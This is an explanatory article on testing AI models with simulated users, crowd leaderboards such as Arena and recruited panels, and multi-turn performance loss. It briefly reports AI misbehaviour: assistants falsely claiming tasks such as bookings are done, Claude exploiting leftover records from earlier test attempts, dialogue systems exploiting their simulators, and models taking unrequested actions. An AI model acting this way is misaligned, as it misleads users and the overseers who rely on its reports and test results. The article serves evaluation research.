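# Testing AI models with thousands of simulated users: methods, costs and validity

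## How simulated users are used to test AI models

User simulation tests a conversational computer system by having a second program take the place of the person. Today that program is usually a language model, the kind of AI that writes the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company that wants to know how its chatbot handles complaints can instruct another language model to play an annoyed customer, connect the two, and collect thousands of conversations without recruiting anybody.

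The *tested model* is the AI whose behaviour the test measures, and the *simulator* is the language model that writes the user's side of the conversation. A *simulated user* is the simulator with a particular goal for one conversation. The goal often comes with a *persona*, a description of a real or invented person (background, traits, writing style) for the simulator to follow.

Tests with simulated users are fast and repeatable, and they spare people from conversations that might upset them. But they measure how the tested model behaves with a simulator, and the results may not hold for people. *Validating Search Query Simulations* (Kruff, Bernard and Schaer, 2026) still described this as an open question for search systems, where researchers have used simulated users for decades.

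### What a fixed list of questions misses

Suppose an online bicycle shop has a chat assistant on its website. The shop refunds any purchase within 30 days, and faulty goods within a year. A customer bought a helmet 40 days ago, and the buckle snapped on the first ride. If a test question states all these facts, a model given the shop's rules will very probably answer that the customer gets a refund. But a real customer may write only that they would like to return a helmet they bought 40 days ago. A good assistant would ask what is wrong with the helmet, while one that replies that the 30 days have passed would quote a rule correctly but turn away a customer entitled to a refund.

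The exam question cannot distinguish between these two assistants because it includes the fact that a good assistant has to ask for. Adding a follow-up question to the list helps little, because the customer's next message depends on the assistant's reply, and the author of the list would have to prepare a response to every reply the assistant might give.

In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued for longer tests because some harms build up over many replies. One slightly biased answer matters little, but many can change how an employer hires. Warm replies that each look harmless can lead a user into emotional dependence. Some behaviour, such as a model's claims to human-like desires, sometimes appears only after a few turns. They give the example of a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months.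 Each reply passes a standard safety test, but the student's decisions and attachments gradually shift.

Ibrahim and colleagues also object that a fixed set of prompts ignores differences between users, although models respond differently to different people. Research they cite found more toxic output in response to African American English than to Standard American English. Their other objection is that scoring a model's wording as manipulative does not show that it affected anyone, which requires measuring a change in a person's beliefs, feelings or actions. This objection also applies to simulated users, since a simulator that writes "you've convinced me" is weak evidence that a person would have changed their mind. Ibrahim and colleagues accept simulation as a form of interactive testing if it captures how a conversation develops and if researchers check the effects on real users. By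 the same standard, a study in which people rate single replies is static, however many people take part.

### Three ways to test a model

An *expert-written test* is a fixed set of questions or scoring criteria that specialists write. It measures whether a model does what the specialists consider right in the situations they thought of. For the bicycle shop, it might be a hundred questions about returns, with answers from the manager. Models are easy to compare because they all get the same questions. The test doesn't explicitly simulate a user, but it still makes unstated assumptions about one. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2023), a monograph on search engines, recommender systems and conversational assistants, points out that standard tests of search engines assume a user who always recognises a relevant document in a list of results. In their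 view, a fixed test is already a crude simulation, and an explicit simulator has the advantage that others can see its assumptions and dispute them.

In a *crowd evaluation*, many ordinary people, paid or volunteer, use or rate the tested model. It measures what people prefer or what they manage to get done. The shop could pay 300 people to act out a return, or send half its real customers to a new assistant and compare the results. Balog and Zhai give several reasons why developers cannot do this for every change they make. Recruitment is expensive. People learn from doing a task, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. Companies can run live comparisons only on systems they are willing to show customers, and a poor one may put customers off. Live comparisons are also slow. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimates that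 they take days or weeks to give a clear result.

A test with simulated users measures how a model performs with one simulator and one set of goals and personas. A shop can send the same simulated customer with the same broken buckle to five different assistants, including versions that no real customer will use. Ibrahim and colleagues think simulation is particularly useful where a study with people would be hard to justify, as with young people's conversations with AI. They also warn that simulators misrepresent marginalised groups and understate the differences within them.

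Tests with simulated users still need people. People have to write the scenarios, and Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, each clear enough that two experts would independently agree on whether an attempt passed. Google Cloud's developer manual *Simulate agent behavior* describes a tool that does part of this work by drafting scenarios with a language model for people to review and edit. If a *judge model*, a language model that scores finished conversations, is used, human experts also need to score a sample and compare verdicts. Real people also need to attempt the same tasks to provide conversations for comparison. Teams can easily leave these conversations out, because the test produces scores without them.

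### One simulated conversation, step by step

At the start of a run, the test software draws a goal and a persona from prepared pools. In this example, the goal is a refund for the helmet, and the persona is an impatient commuter who writes short messages without punctuation. Balog and Zhai list persona traits that researchers have varied, including patience (how many turns the user will put up with), cooperativeness (how readily the user supplies information) and experience with search. The goal comes with facts that the tested model does not have, such as the order number and the state of the buckle.

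The software then writes the goal and persona into the simulator's instructions. These might require the simulator to write only the customer's messages, one at a time, and to write an agreed stop word once the customer has the refund or gives up. They might also require it to mention the buckle only if the assistant asks about the helmet's condition, and to invent no other facts. Google Cloud's tool hides the corresponding text, a "conversation plan", from the tested model. The tested model receives the customer's messages, the shop's instructions, and tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds.

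The two models then take turns. The commuter's first message asks to return a helmet bought 40 days ago. The tested model replies, the software adds the reply to the conversation record, and the simulator receives the whole record and writes the next message. Balog and Zhai describe the simulator as a function π that maps a state (*T*, *U*, *S*, *H*) to the user's next action, where *T* is the task, *U* the user, *S* the system and *H* the interaction so far. A list of questions doesn't take *H* into account. In this run, the tested model asks whether anything is wrong with the helmet, the commuter writes that the buckle broke, and the tested model finds the order and issues the refund.

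The conversation ends when the simulator writes the stop word or when the software reaches a limit on turns. Without a limit, two language models can keep answering each other indefinitely. Google Cloud's default limit is five turns, so an assistant that needs six to reach a correct refund would fail.

A rule or a judge model can score each conversation. In this example, the rule checks the shop's database for a refund of the right amount. Anthropic stresses the difference between what an assistant says and what it has done, since an assistant can say a flight is booked when the reservation system has no booking. Rules are cheap to run and exact, but they can be too rigid. In one airline task, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the rule marked the attempt as a failure. A judge model can assess qualities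 that a database doesn't record, such as the clarity of an explanation, by checking the transcript against written criteria. Anthropic recommends judging each criterion separately and letting the judge model answer "Unknown" when the transcript doesn't contain enough information.

The software resets the shop's database before the next conversation because leftover records can distort the results. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage from records left by earlier attempts. Fifty goals, twenty personas and three attempts at each combination make 3,000 conversations, and the success rate is the share that end as they should. Each combination is repeated because the same model can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. An assistant that handles a request correctly 75% of the time gets it right three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³),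 and the second figure is more informative for a shop that wants every customer to get the right answer.

### From scripted callers to language models

Researchers were building simulated users in the 1990s, before today's chatbots existed. They used them mostly to train spoken dialogue systems, the telephone programs that book flights or read out cinema times. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) explain in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* that designers wanted these programs to learn by trial and error which question to ask next, but had too few real calls to train them on. Collections typically held about a thousand annotated dialogues, while one group's system had some 10⁸⁷ possible dialogue states. A simulated caller could supply as many practice calls as the program needed.

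Some early simulators followed fixed rules and so lacked the variety of real callers. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a statistical alternative, which *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) calls the first user simulator. It used records of real calls to estimate P(*user act* | *previous system act*), the probability of each user response given only what the system had just said, and chose the most likely one. Because it ignored the rest of the conversation, a simulated caller could give New York as the departure city and, one question later, as the destination.

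Later designs gave the caller a goal that stayed fixed throughout the call. Agenda-based simulators turned the goal into a list of points still to raise and updated the list after each turn. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes a run as starting with a random goal hidden from the dialogue system, and runs still start in much the same way. These simulators followed rules, which made them easy to inspect, but somebody had to write the rules for every new subject. Neural networks could learn the caller's behaviour from data, though *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that this made simulators less transparent. Language models then let developers describe the user in ordinary sentences. This change happened quickly. Balog and Zhai's survey describes a simulator from 2022 that still needed special training on example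 dialogues to answer a search system's questions, and one from 2023 that worked from a written description and a few samples.

Older research found that programs can learn to exploit the simulated users that train them, a problem that also matters for newer tests. Schatzmann and colleagues report that the standard practice was to test a dialogue program on the same simulator that had trained it. On that test, every trained program beat the hand-written ones. Programs trained with a crude simulated caller did badly when researchers switched simulators. Even the better programs had learned to ask for departure city, destination, date, time, airline and seat all at once, because no simulated caller ever lost patience or got confused. In 2009, Schatzmann and Young tested a simulator against real users and found that better automatic scores did not guarantee better results with people, as *How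 to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) recounts.

### Three kinds of validity

Whether a simulator is good enough depends on its purpose, and it can be judged by three standards. *Behavioural validity* is the degree to which simulated users write and act as real users do. Researchers assess it by comparing features such as message length or the share of requested facts that users supply, or by asking a person or a program to pick out the simulated conversations. *Outcome validity* is the degree to which the tested model's results with simulated users match its results with real ones. For example, if 52% of real customers get their refund, about 52% of simulated customers should too. *Rank agreement* is the degree to which simulated and real users put several tested models in the same order. Balog and Zhai call predicting performance with real users the ultimate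 measure of a simulator, but add that getting the order right is sufficient when the aim is to compare systems.

The bicycle shop example shows how far the three can diverge. Suppose the shop is choosing between three assistants, and every customer's helmet has a broken buckle. If the customer does not mention the buckle, assistant A asks about the helmet's condition 80% of the time, B 20% of the time, and C never. Once the fault is known, A issues the refund correctly in 90% of cases, B in all cases, and C in 80%. Let *d* be the share of customers who mention the buckle unprompted. The success rates are 0.9 × (*d* + 0.8(1 − *d*)) for A, *d* + 0.2(1 − *d*) for B, and 0.8*d* for C.

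Among real customers, *d* is 40%. The shop tries two simulators. One writes stiff, over-polite messages and volunteers the fault 70% of the time. The other copies the way customers type, including their spelling mistakes, and volunteers the fault 90% of the time.

| Assistant | Real customers (*d* = 40%) | Stiff simulator (*d* = 70%) | Natural-sounding simulator (*d* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79% | 85% | 88% |
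| B | 52% | 76% | 92% |
| C | 32% | 56% | 72% |

The stiff simulator's success rates are all wrong, two of them by 24 percentage points, but they still rank the assistants correctly. The natural-sounding simulator incorrectly ranks B first. A shop that relied on that ranking would install B, which fails almost half the customers with a valid claim.

Kendall's τ is a common measure of rank agreement. It takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0. The stiff simulator scores 3/3 = 1, and the natural-sounding one scores (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

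*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same customer service tasks, taken from a test called τ-bench. The simulators gave more information up front than the people did and pushed back less when things went wrong.

A simulator can pass a behavioural check and still mispredict outcomes if the check measures one behaviour, such as spelling, and the outcome depends on another, such as openness. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested this for simulated users of search engines. The usual check of realism trains a classifier to tell real sessions from simulated ones; a score of 0.5 means that it cannot, and 1 that it always can. On one large search log, two simulators scored 0.91 and 0.92, so both were easy to tell from real users. One ranked ten search systems in nearly the same order as the log's reference labels, which mark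 the relevant documents for each query (τ = 0.82). The other, which clicked on results by their position and ignored their content, produced a nearly random order (τ = 0.07). On a different collection, the simulator that the classifier spotted most easily had the best rank agreement. Across 48 runs, the classifier's score had almost no correlation with rank agreement (0.09), whereas agreement tended to be lower when simulated and real users differed more in how far down the page they clicked (−0.43).

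These were simple models of clicking, and the ten search systems were artificial, so the figures do not apply to chat, though the mechanism plausibly does. A realism check is informative to the extent that it covers the behaviour that success depends on. For the bicycle shop, that means counting how often customers mention the fault.

Rank agreement is also harder to achieve when the systems are closer in quality. *AutoSim* (2026) used a simulator to rank fourteen conversational search systems and compared the result with the official ranking by NIST, the US standards institute. Overall τ was 0.65, which means that roughly five pairs in six came out in the same order. Among the six systems closest in quality, τ fell to 0.33, though the same comparison gave 0.87 on the following year's systems. Developers often face this difficulty because they want to compare a model with a slightly altered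 version of itself.

A developer deciding whether a chatbot is safe to release needs to know how often it fails. This cannot be worked out from a correct ranking, since the best of five candidates could have any failure rate. Simulated success rates also depend on the simulator, and in *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) saw them move by up to 9 percentage points when they changed only the simulator. Agreement between several simulators is not enough to establish the true rate, because they may share an error, as *Wrong Together* (2026) cautions in a study of simulated survey populations. Both simulators in the table, for example, put B's success rate above 75%, when only 52% of real customers get their refund from it. A modest number of real conversations would reveal this mistake, but more simulated ones would not. Balog and Zhai accordingly place simulation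 in the middle of the testing process, where it narrows many variants down to the few worth trying on people.

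## Chatbot Arena: evaluation by a volunteer crowd

The largest evaluation of AI models by real users takes place on a website where anyone can talk to leading models for free. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became Arena in January 2026. Arena avoids much of the cost of recruiting people because visitors come for the free models and give their opinions while using them.

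A visitor types a prompt and receives two answers side by side, from "Model A" and "Model B". The site picks both models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. They can vote for either model, declare a tie or reject both answers as bad, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). The site calls this a battle and reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, but those votes do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

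### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would be misleading, because a model that mostly meets weak opponents wins more often. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors that have not all met each other. It gives each competitor *i* a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Suppose X wins 60 of its 100 battles against Y. The best-fitting strengths then have a ratio of 60/40, which makes X 1.5 times as strong as Y. If Y also wins 60 of 100 against Z, X is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as strong as Z, and the method predicts that X would beat Z in 2.25/3.25 = 69% of battles, even though the two have never been compared. If they are later compared and X wins only half the time, no set of strengths fits all three results exactly, so the software picks the strengths that make all the votes together most probable.

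The leaderboard shows strengths on the scale of chess ratings, where *R* is 400 × log₁₀ π plus a constant. In terms of ratings, the formula becomes

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400)).

For a model rated 1300 against one rated 1200, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is 0.56, the higher-rated model should win 1/1.56 = 64% of battles, if a tie counts as half a win. A 10-point lead gives a win rate of 51%, an advantage few users would notice, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. These predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every model would not change them. A rating of 1300 therefore does not show how often a model's answers are correct.

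Ratings also have a margin of error. After 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a model's win rate is uncertain by about 3 percentage points in either direction (at 95% confidence), which corresponds to about 22 rating points. Since November 2025, Arena has shown a "rank spread" beside each model's position, which gives the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow.

### Size, ownership and rules

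*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported 240,000 votes after the site's first months. By the end of June 2026, Arena had counted more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million users a month. Most conversations produce no vote, partly because the site also offers ordinary chat with a single model.

In 2025 the organisers formed a company, now called Arena Intelligence Inc., and promised that the site, then called LMArena, would stay neutral. The company raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), and its annualised revenue has passed $100 million. This revenue comes from selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks are also its customers.

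Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, date from 30 April 2026. To appear on the leaderboard, a model needs at least 1,000 votes and must be publicly available or soon to be. Developers can also test unreleased models under code names. They may enter several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any variant. If they release a tested model, its score counts as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Arena shares conversations from these tests with the developer.

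### What the crowd adds and what it misses

Arena's visitors bring their own questions, whereas experts writing a test have to guess what users will ask, and somebody has to give a simulator a goal. The gathered questions also change over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, reports that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The votes are also real preferences, which a simulator cannot supply. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

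But people can prefer an answer that does not help them. A visitor who asks about returning a broken helmet votes on how two answers read, and nobody checks whether either would have led to a refund. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) cites evidence that human feedback gives too little weight to factual errors and favours answers that sound assertive. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users with typical questions. This seems too harsh where visitors can check the answer themselves, for instance by running code, but fair where they asked because they did not know the answer. A high rating is also not good evidence that a model can play a convincing customer.

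Quick votes are poorly suited to evaluating long tasks. At the time of the audit, Arena also cut off prompts at 12,000 characters. Some newer sites have visitors compare larger pieces of work. On *DSArena* (2026), for example, two models each carry out a complete data analysis and produce a report. Even there, people judge the work soon after they receive it, so the votes would not reveal a gradual change like the one in Ibrahim and colleagues' example, where a student slowly becomes attached to an AI companion.

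Arena also probably misses many of the conversations in which a bad answer does the most harm. Its FAQ advises visitors to leave out sensitive information because the company may share conversations with developers and publish some of them for research, so somebody in a mental health crisis would have good reason to go elsewhere. In October 2026 the company added an alignment ranking. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), it covers whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. These are failures in everyday use, and the ranking does not change who comes to the site or what they are willing to discuss there.

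### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the organisers' reply

Developers advertise their Arena rank, which gives them a reason to aim for it directly. Singh and colleagues examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site. Their best-known finding is that Meta privately tested 27 unreleased variants between January and March 2025, shortly before it launched its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10. They found none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because the researchers identified a variant's owner by asking the model who had made it.

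A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap. With margins of about 20 points each, a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But the objection still holds, because a developer that can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one.

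A margin of error of 22 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11, and the largest of 27 random errors is on average about two standard deviations above zero. If Meta's 27 variants had all been equally good and had 1,000 votes each, the best score would therefore have been about 22 points too high, enough to turn an even contest into a predicted 53% win rate. Arena estimates an advantage of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues suggest larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. Arena objects that these figures come from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues chose how much the variants differed in quality.

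New votes after release remove the part of a variant's advantage that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from a real difference in how much the crowd likes each variant. Arena regards this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That benefit depends on whether the variant that Arena's voters like best is also best for other people. The Llama 4 launch showed how the two can differ. Willison (2025) quotes the organisers' complaint that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The organisers then added the version that Meta had released.

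Singh and colleagues also trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena battles. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a Llama model. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 64.4% and 65.9%. This suggests that a developer with more Arena data can climb the ranking without improving its model in general. The audit estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses a model instead of people to judge the comparisons, so the experiment does not measure how much the models would have gained with real voters. It is still good evidence that training on Arena's prompts helps with similar prompts. Arena often receives similar prompts, and 7.3% of the prompts from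 December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month.

The two sides also disagreed about how much of the data goes to open models, which anybody can download. Arena put the share at 40.9% and objected that the audit reported 8.8%. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of "open". In the audit, 8.9% goes to "fully open-source" models and another 29.7% to models with downloadable weights, for a total of 38.6%.

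Retiring models can also distort the ratings. The audit found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the organisers listed only 47 as retired. Bradley–Terry ratings assume that a model's strength stays the same from one battle to the next, but visitors' questions change, and a retired model keeps a rating based on old ones. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through, as the tasks changed, altered the order of the others. Uneven numbers of battles can also make rankings less accurate. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a study in which Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had the same number of comparisons. Arena says that it reweights the votes to correct for how often it shows each model.

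Singh and colleagues called private testing an "unstated policy". Arena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024, and LMSYS (2024), the research group then running Arena, had indeed described anonymous tests of unreleased models. But Arena also promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, so the earlier rules had evidently not made this clear. The current rules do, and Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. It has not adopted two of the audit's main recommendations: a fixed limit on private variants (Singh and colleagues suggested three at a time) and publication of every score.

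### A recruited panel: HUMAINE

None of these changes would reveal who the voters are. Suppose younger people prefer model X to model Y 60% of the time, and older people prefer it 40% of the time. On a site where 80% of voters are young, X wins 56% of battles. In a country where 30% of adults are young, it would win 46%. More votes from the same site would make the 56% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 46%.

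If researchers know each voter's age, they can correct for this by calculating a result for each age group and weighting it by the group's share of the population. Petrova and colleagues did so in HUMAINE, a study by Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research. Their 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. The researchers recruited similar numbers for each of 22 groups, defined by country and either age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and weighted the results with census data. Participants chose their own topics, sent at least three messages (the median conversation had six turns) and compared the models overall and on four specific qualities.

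Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. On HELM, a collection of standard tests, it ranked 13th at the time. Age divided participants more than anything else the study recorded. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth.

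Some of this movement is probably noise. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or only about 130 to 190 per model, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate even in the full sample. But the groups were similar in size on all three dimensions, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why the shifts were about twice as large for age.

A panel does not solve every problem of the volunteer crowd. HUMAINE covered only two countries and short conversations. It also sent each participant message to both models to keep the comparison fair. If one model asked what was wrong with the helmet and the other refused the refund, the reply "the buckle broke" would go to both, giving the second model a fact it had failed to ask for. This hides some of the differences that a test with separate conversations could measure.

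Participants also found it hard to judge safety. They declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on "trust, ethics and safety", but in only 10% when judging which model was better overall. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9% of conversations, so serious topics did come up. The models may have been equally safe, or the conversations may have given them too few chances to go wrong. Petrova and colleagues recommend studying these qualities in specific scenarios, such as high-stakes requests for advice.

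## Chat assistants: simulated problem-solving conversations checked against real ones

People choose their own topics on Arena and in HUMAINE, so neither can measure how much the conversation itself changes a model's performance. That requires giving a model the same task both as a complete request and piece by piece. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, the models scored 39% lower when the request arrived in pieces. No people took part, so the experiment cannot show whether real users run into the same trouble. ChatBench and SimulatorArena collected real conversations and compared simulators with them.

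### From a complete request to a conversation

Laban and colleagues started from existing test questions with known answers. In one school maths problem, a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses two to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The researchers split the problem into five pieces. The first is the question of how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. The other four give the opponent (Jay's sister), the hourly output, the target and the melting rate. A language model drafted the pieces, and the researchers checked and edited every one by hand, which took about three hours per 100 tasks.

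The simulator, GPT-4o-mini, has all the pieces and the conversation so far. In each turn it reveals at most one piece, choosing the one that fits best and rewording it slightly. For example, if the tested model asks whether any snowballs get lost, the simulator can bring up the melting. The tested model gets no warning that more information is coming. Whenever the model offers a solution, the software extracts the answer and scores it. The conversation ends at the first correct answer or when no pieces remain.

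The tested model's score for a conversation is the score of its best attempt. Suppose it learns the output and the target first, and answers "three hours". Because that is wrong, the simulator goes on to mention the melting, and the model can still earn full marks by changing its answer to five. This rule favours conversations, because a model that receives the complete problem gets only one attempt. Laban and colleagues also read several hundred transcripts and found mistakes by the simulator or the scoring software in fewer than 5%, and mistakes that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%.

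The experiment covered six kinds of task, with 90 to 120 examples of each. Every model attempted each example ten times in each of three formats: the original request, all the pieces as a list in a single message, and the pieces spread over several turns. The list is a control that shows whether a model has trouble with the rewording itself, apart from any trouble with multiple turns. Laban and colleagues estimate that all the simulations together cost about $5,000.

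The results for GPT-4.1, one of the stronger models, are typical. The figures for captions and summaries are quality scores from 0 to 100, and the others are percentages of correct solutions.

| Task (GPT-4.1) | Complete request | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
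| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

All 15 models did worse in conversation on every kind of task they attempted. The average loss was 39% of the score for the complete request, about the same as a fall from 90 to 55. When the pieces of the request were in one message, models kept 95% of their original score on average, so rewording explains only a small part of the loss.

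### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues used the ten scores *S*₁, …, *S*₁₀ for each task to calculate three figures, which they then averaged over tasks:

average performance *P* = (*S*₁ + … + *S*₁₀) / 10

aptitude *A* = the 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability *U* = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile.

Aptitude estimates how well a model does in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, aptitude fell from 83 to 71 and unreliability rose from 13 to 50. Laban and colleagues conclude that models do worse in conversation mainly because they become less reliable, with only a small loss of aptitude.

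Four of the six kinds of task have only right and wrong answers, scored 100 and 0. For these tasks, this conclusion partly follows from the definitions of aptitude and unreliability. If a model solves a task in eight of ten runs, the 90th percentile is 100 and the 10th is 0, so aptitude and unreliability are both 100. If it solves the task in only two of ten runs, both figures are still 100, although average performance (*P*) has dropped from 80 to 20. A model can therefore fail far more often without losing much measured aptitude. *P* is more useful to a user who will have the conversation only once.

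Judging by the transcripts, models fail because they often propose a full solution too early and fill the gaps with assumptions. They then build on that attempt even after the user has supplied information that contradicts it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, did no better. Their replies were a third longer than other models' replies, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Language models choose their words partly at random, but removing most of this randomness still left unreliability at about 30. Warning the models that the request might be incomplete raised scores by only about 1%. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every new message helped more, with an improvement of 15–20%, but scores stayed below those for the complete request.

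### Do people reveal tasks this way?

Laban and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test rather than a measurement of natural conversation. The simulated user always states its overall aim first, never changes its mind, and always reveals everything eventually. Real users misunderstand terms, give up in frustration or want something impossible, so the researchers think losses in real conversations are probably larger.

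This is plausible but not certain, because people can do helpful things that the simulator cannot. The simulator only supplies the next piece of the request, whereas a person can tell the model that its answer is wrong, or paste the whole request into a new chat, which Laban and colleagues recommend because it works.

Splitting requests into very small pieces might also exaggerate the problem. To test this, the researchers took 31 complex tasks and split each into different numbers of pieces, from two to eight. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with the complete request, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. Most of the increase came from splitting the request in two, so a user who holds back a single important fact may already get unreliable answers. The researchers chose only tasks that could be split into eight pieces, when three to five was usual, so the result applies to demanding tasks.

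How often people hold something back is harder to establish. Laban and colleagues cite ChatBench as evidence that users state the complete task only 34% of the time, but that figure measures something narrower. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) counted conversations in which the user's first real message closely matched the set question, the model answered it, and the user submitted that answer. The 34% excludes anyone who copied out the whole question and then rejected the model's answer, so the share who stated everything at the start must be at least that high and could be much higher. The participants also had a complete written question in front of them, which people with problems of their own usually do not.

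Real follow-up questions offer indirect support. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. But the follow-ups were different questions and may have been harder. Laban and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem by keeping the task the same, but its user follows a script. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) identifies such uniform user behaviour as a general limitation of these tests.

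### Results with newer models

The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. The committee that gave the paper an award at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, discussed the models' age but judged the conclusions still relevant (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, 2026). Laban's team has since repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss shrank from 39% to 33% (*Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, The Decoder, February 2026). The improvement was largest in Python, where some models lost only 10–20%.

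*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, September 2026) found smaller losses in a larger experiment on a different kind of task. The study ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, using 750 factual questions that require several linked facts. It scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct one. When the models answered from memory, splitting the question lowered the average score from 23 to 19, a loss of 17%. When the models could search a collection of documents using everything the user had written so far, the loss was 11.7%. Unreliability rose by 47%.

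The size of the drop varied widely between models. OpenAI's 5.6 Luna had the highest scores of the ten but dropped 5.4 points in conversation, while Google's Gemma 4 dropped only 0.7. Language models therefore don't inevitably get lost in conversation, and a high score on complete questions doesn't guarantee a small drop.

Handa and Azad also found that rewording mattered more than it had for Laban and colleagues. Models answering from memory lost four points in conversation, but they lost 2.5 points even when they received all the reworded pieces in one message. With a common type of search that matches texts by meaning, rewording lowered scores by 7.2 points, and conversation then raised them by 1.2 because each turn allowed another search. Without the single-message control, all of these changes would have looked like effects of conversation.

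Developers can also train models to handle multi-turn conversations better. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) rewarded a model for declining to answer while information was missing, which raised its score on Laban and colleagues' test from 62.6% to 75.1%. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training largely closed the gap in five models. Both measured the improvement with simulated users, and the telephone programs of the 2000s showed how easily a system can adapt to its simulator. A model that has learned to wait for more information may help someone who is still explaining a problem but annoy someone who has finished.

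### ChatBench: exam questions with real users

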